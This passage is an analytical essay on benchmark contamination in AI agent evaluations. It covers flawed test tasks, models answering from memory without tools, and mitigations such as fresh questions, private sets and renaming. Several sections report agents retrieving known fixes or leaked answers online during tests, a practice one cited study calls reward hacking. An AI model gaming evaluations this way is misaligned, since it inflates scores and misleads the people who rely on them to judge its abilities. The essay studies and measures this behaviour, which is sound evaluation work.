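Prior exposure to a task matters more when its tests are unfair. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best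 score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation because of the quality of the tasks, not contamination. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, which may help explain how the best score exceeded the roughly 70% of tasks that are sound.

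A simple check for web research is to take away the agent's tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with six models on BrowseComp, a Chinese counterpart, HLE and GAIA. With four attempts per question, the models found the correct answer to 20% to 62% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. MiniMax M2.5 found the correct answer to 44.5% of BrowseComp questions.

As the paper acknowledges, this does not prove that the models memorised the benchmarks, because a model may have learned a fact without having seen the question about it. Answering without tools is unsurprising on HLE, which mainly tests knowledge. On BrowseComp, it means that a high score partly measures what the model had learned before it started searching.

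Knowledge from pretraining distorts comparisons between different models more than comparisons of one model before and after fine-tuning, because the two versions of that model share the same pretraining. Before its *DIVE* training, Qwen3-8B scored only 1.3% on BrowseComp, even with search, so it evidently remembered few of the answers. Training might have taught it to make better use of what it remembered, but that probably doesn't explain most of its 15-point gain. The gap between it and the larger models on BrowseComp is harder to interpret.

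### Answers that agents find during the test

An agent that has never seen a benchmark may still find the answers online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined this for Cursor, which makes coding software. Jain used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's own history. Jain then removed the history and blocked most of the internet.

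| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus 4.8 retrieved a fix in about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell by only 14 points under the restriction, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix. The restriction also blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, which may account for part of the drop. However, a fix remembered from training still counts towards the restricted score.

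The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, which may help explain a much lower estimate from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hamin and Edelman searched the center's past runs and report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a different benchmark, succeeded because of leaked solutions.

BrowseComp answers have also appeared online. In a correction to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic identified 11 questions that a team of agents had answered in an unintended way. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

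In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied medical questions, many of which circulate on exam-preparation sites. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked answers can't have raised its score much.

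The effect on HLE is also smaller than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4%, but their main agent found the explicit answer to only 3 of the 149 HLE questions they used, which could raise its score by at most two percentage points. The 4% figure apparently comes from comparing scores on all the questions with scores on those for which no benchmark-related site turned up, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

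In the study, finding a question's text without its answer did not consistently help the agent. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, the agent answered 62% of such questions correctly, compared with 84% when its search had only turned up a benchmark-related site. The text probably did not cause the lower score, since harder questions lead to longer searches, which are more likely to turn up the question. This result is only mildly reassuring about *DIVE*'s examples, because seeing a question during a test is different from training on tasks modelled on it.

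### Why closed models have no labels

For a closed model, an outsider cannot fill in any of the five columns with confidence. A company that sells a coding agent has probably trained it with a shell and an editor, so SWE-bench Verified probably has no new tools for that model. Many of *DIVE*'s 373 tools, however, may be new to Gemini-3-Pro. DIVE-Eval, the "in-distribution" test, could therefore be further from Gemini's training data than any other benchmark in the comparison. Gemini scored far lower on it than on SWE-bench Verified, which is in the tier for distant tests.

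Questioning a model, as OpenAI did, can reveal that it has seen a task but cannot establish that it hasn't, because a better prompt might have made it recall the task. The commercial research agents that Wang and colleagues tested also did not show their search queries or intermediate steps, only final answers, summaries and a list of pages visited. Open weights do not solve the problem, since anyone can run GPT-OSS-120B but cannot read its training data. An accurate table would need a third entry, "unknown", beside "shift" and "no shift".

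### Making and checking unfamiliar tests

One remedy is to write questions about events after training. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers solved about the same share of both (31% and 30%).

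Such a test works only for a limited time, because its questions date from the first half of 2026 and models trained since then may know the facts. A search agent could also find the benchmark on Hugging Face. Even when the benchmark is new, the work is familiar, since its writers practised on BrowseComp questions and its agents search, read pages and run code. Relative to *DIVE*'s data, it would be a shift in task and toolset, as BrowseComp is.

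A private test set stays unseen for longer than a public one. Epoch AI describes CursorBench, which Cursor built from its users' coding sessions, and Jain prefers such tests because their solutions are not on the public web. But outsiders cannot inspect the tasks for faults, and OpenAI's audits show that even a widely used test can contain many. Cursor also develops one of the models that it ranks. If it trains that model on similar sessions, the test could be closer to that model's training data than to any competitor's, even without contamination.

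Benchmark developers can restrict only part of a benchmark. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests that they could share solutions only on request. OpenAI recommends using passwords and adding canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let AI developers find benchmark files and exclude them from training. These measures fail once someone reposts a question elsewhere without the string, as often happens with medical exams.

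No earlier model can have trained on a newly written tool, but many of the invented tools in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, such as `delete_file`, closely resemble existing ones. Writing a new tool definition is easy, but inventing a useful function with no counterpart in a model's training is much harder.

Changing names tests whether a model depends on recognising them. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 security puzzles in which an agent has to recover a secret from a Python program, and made 24 versions of each, including the original, that all do the same thing. Across 13 model configurations, agents succeeded at least 96% of the time when only the names of variables, functions and classes changed. Adding several kinds of useless code lowered success to 64.0%, and also changing the names lowered it to 55.7%.

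These results are some evidence against simple pattern matching, but the researchers had chosen puzzles that strong models could already solve, and a model that can work out the answer from scratch does not need to have memorised it. The changes also left the secret itself intact, so a model that had memorised it could still submit it. The experiment renamed code rather than tools. *ScrambleToolBench* did rename tools, but it also removed their descriptions, so a lower score there does not show that the model had memorised anything.

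A similarity measure could replace the yes-or-no label for each test tool with a score for how similar it is to the training tools. The table compares some of the test tools with the closest tools in *DIVE*'s training pool, with closeness judged by hand from Chen and colleagues' lists.

| Test tool | Closest training tool | Similarity in function |
|---|---|---|
| Web search (Finance Agent Benchmark) | `search` | The same |
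| Page parser (Finance Agent Benchmark) | `browse` | Close, since both extract text from a page |
| EDGAR search (Finance Agent Benchmark) | `stock_balancesheet` | Partial, since one finds documents and the other returns figures |
| Command line (SWE-bench Verified) | `code_execution` | Partial, since both run what the agent writes |
| POST to patient records (MedAgentBench) | None | None |

By this comparison, the Finance Agent Benchmark's tools are much less new than MedAgentBench's, although both have the same tool-pool label. But another person might judge the middle rows differently. An automatic comparison of descriptions would be more consistent, but ToolMaster's similarity groups show that it can match tools that share a subject but do different jobs. Either method also requires the list of training tools, which the developers of closed models do not publish, and leaves out pretraining.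 Qwen3-8B had no command-line tool in its *DIVE* training, but its pretraining data almost certainly included many shell commands.
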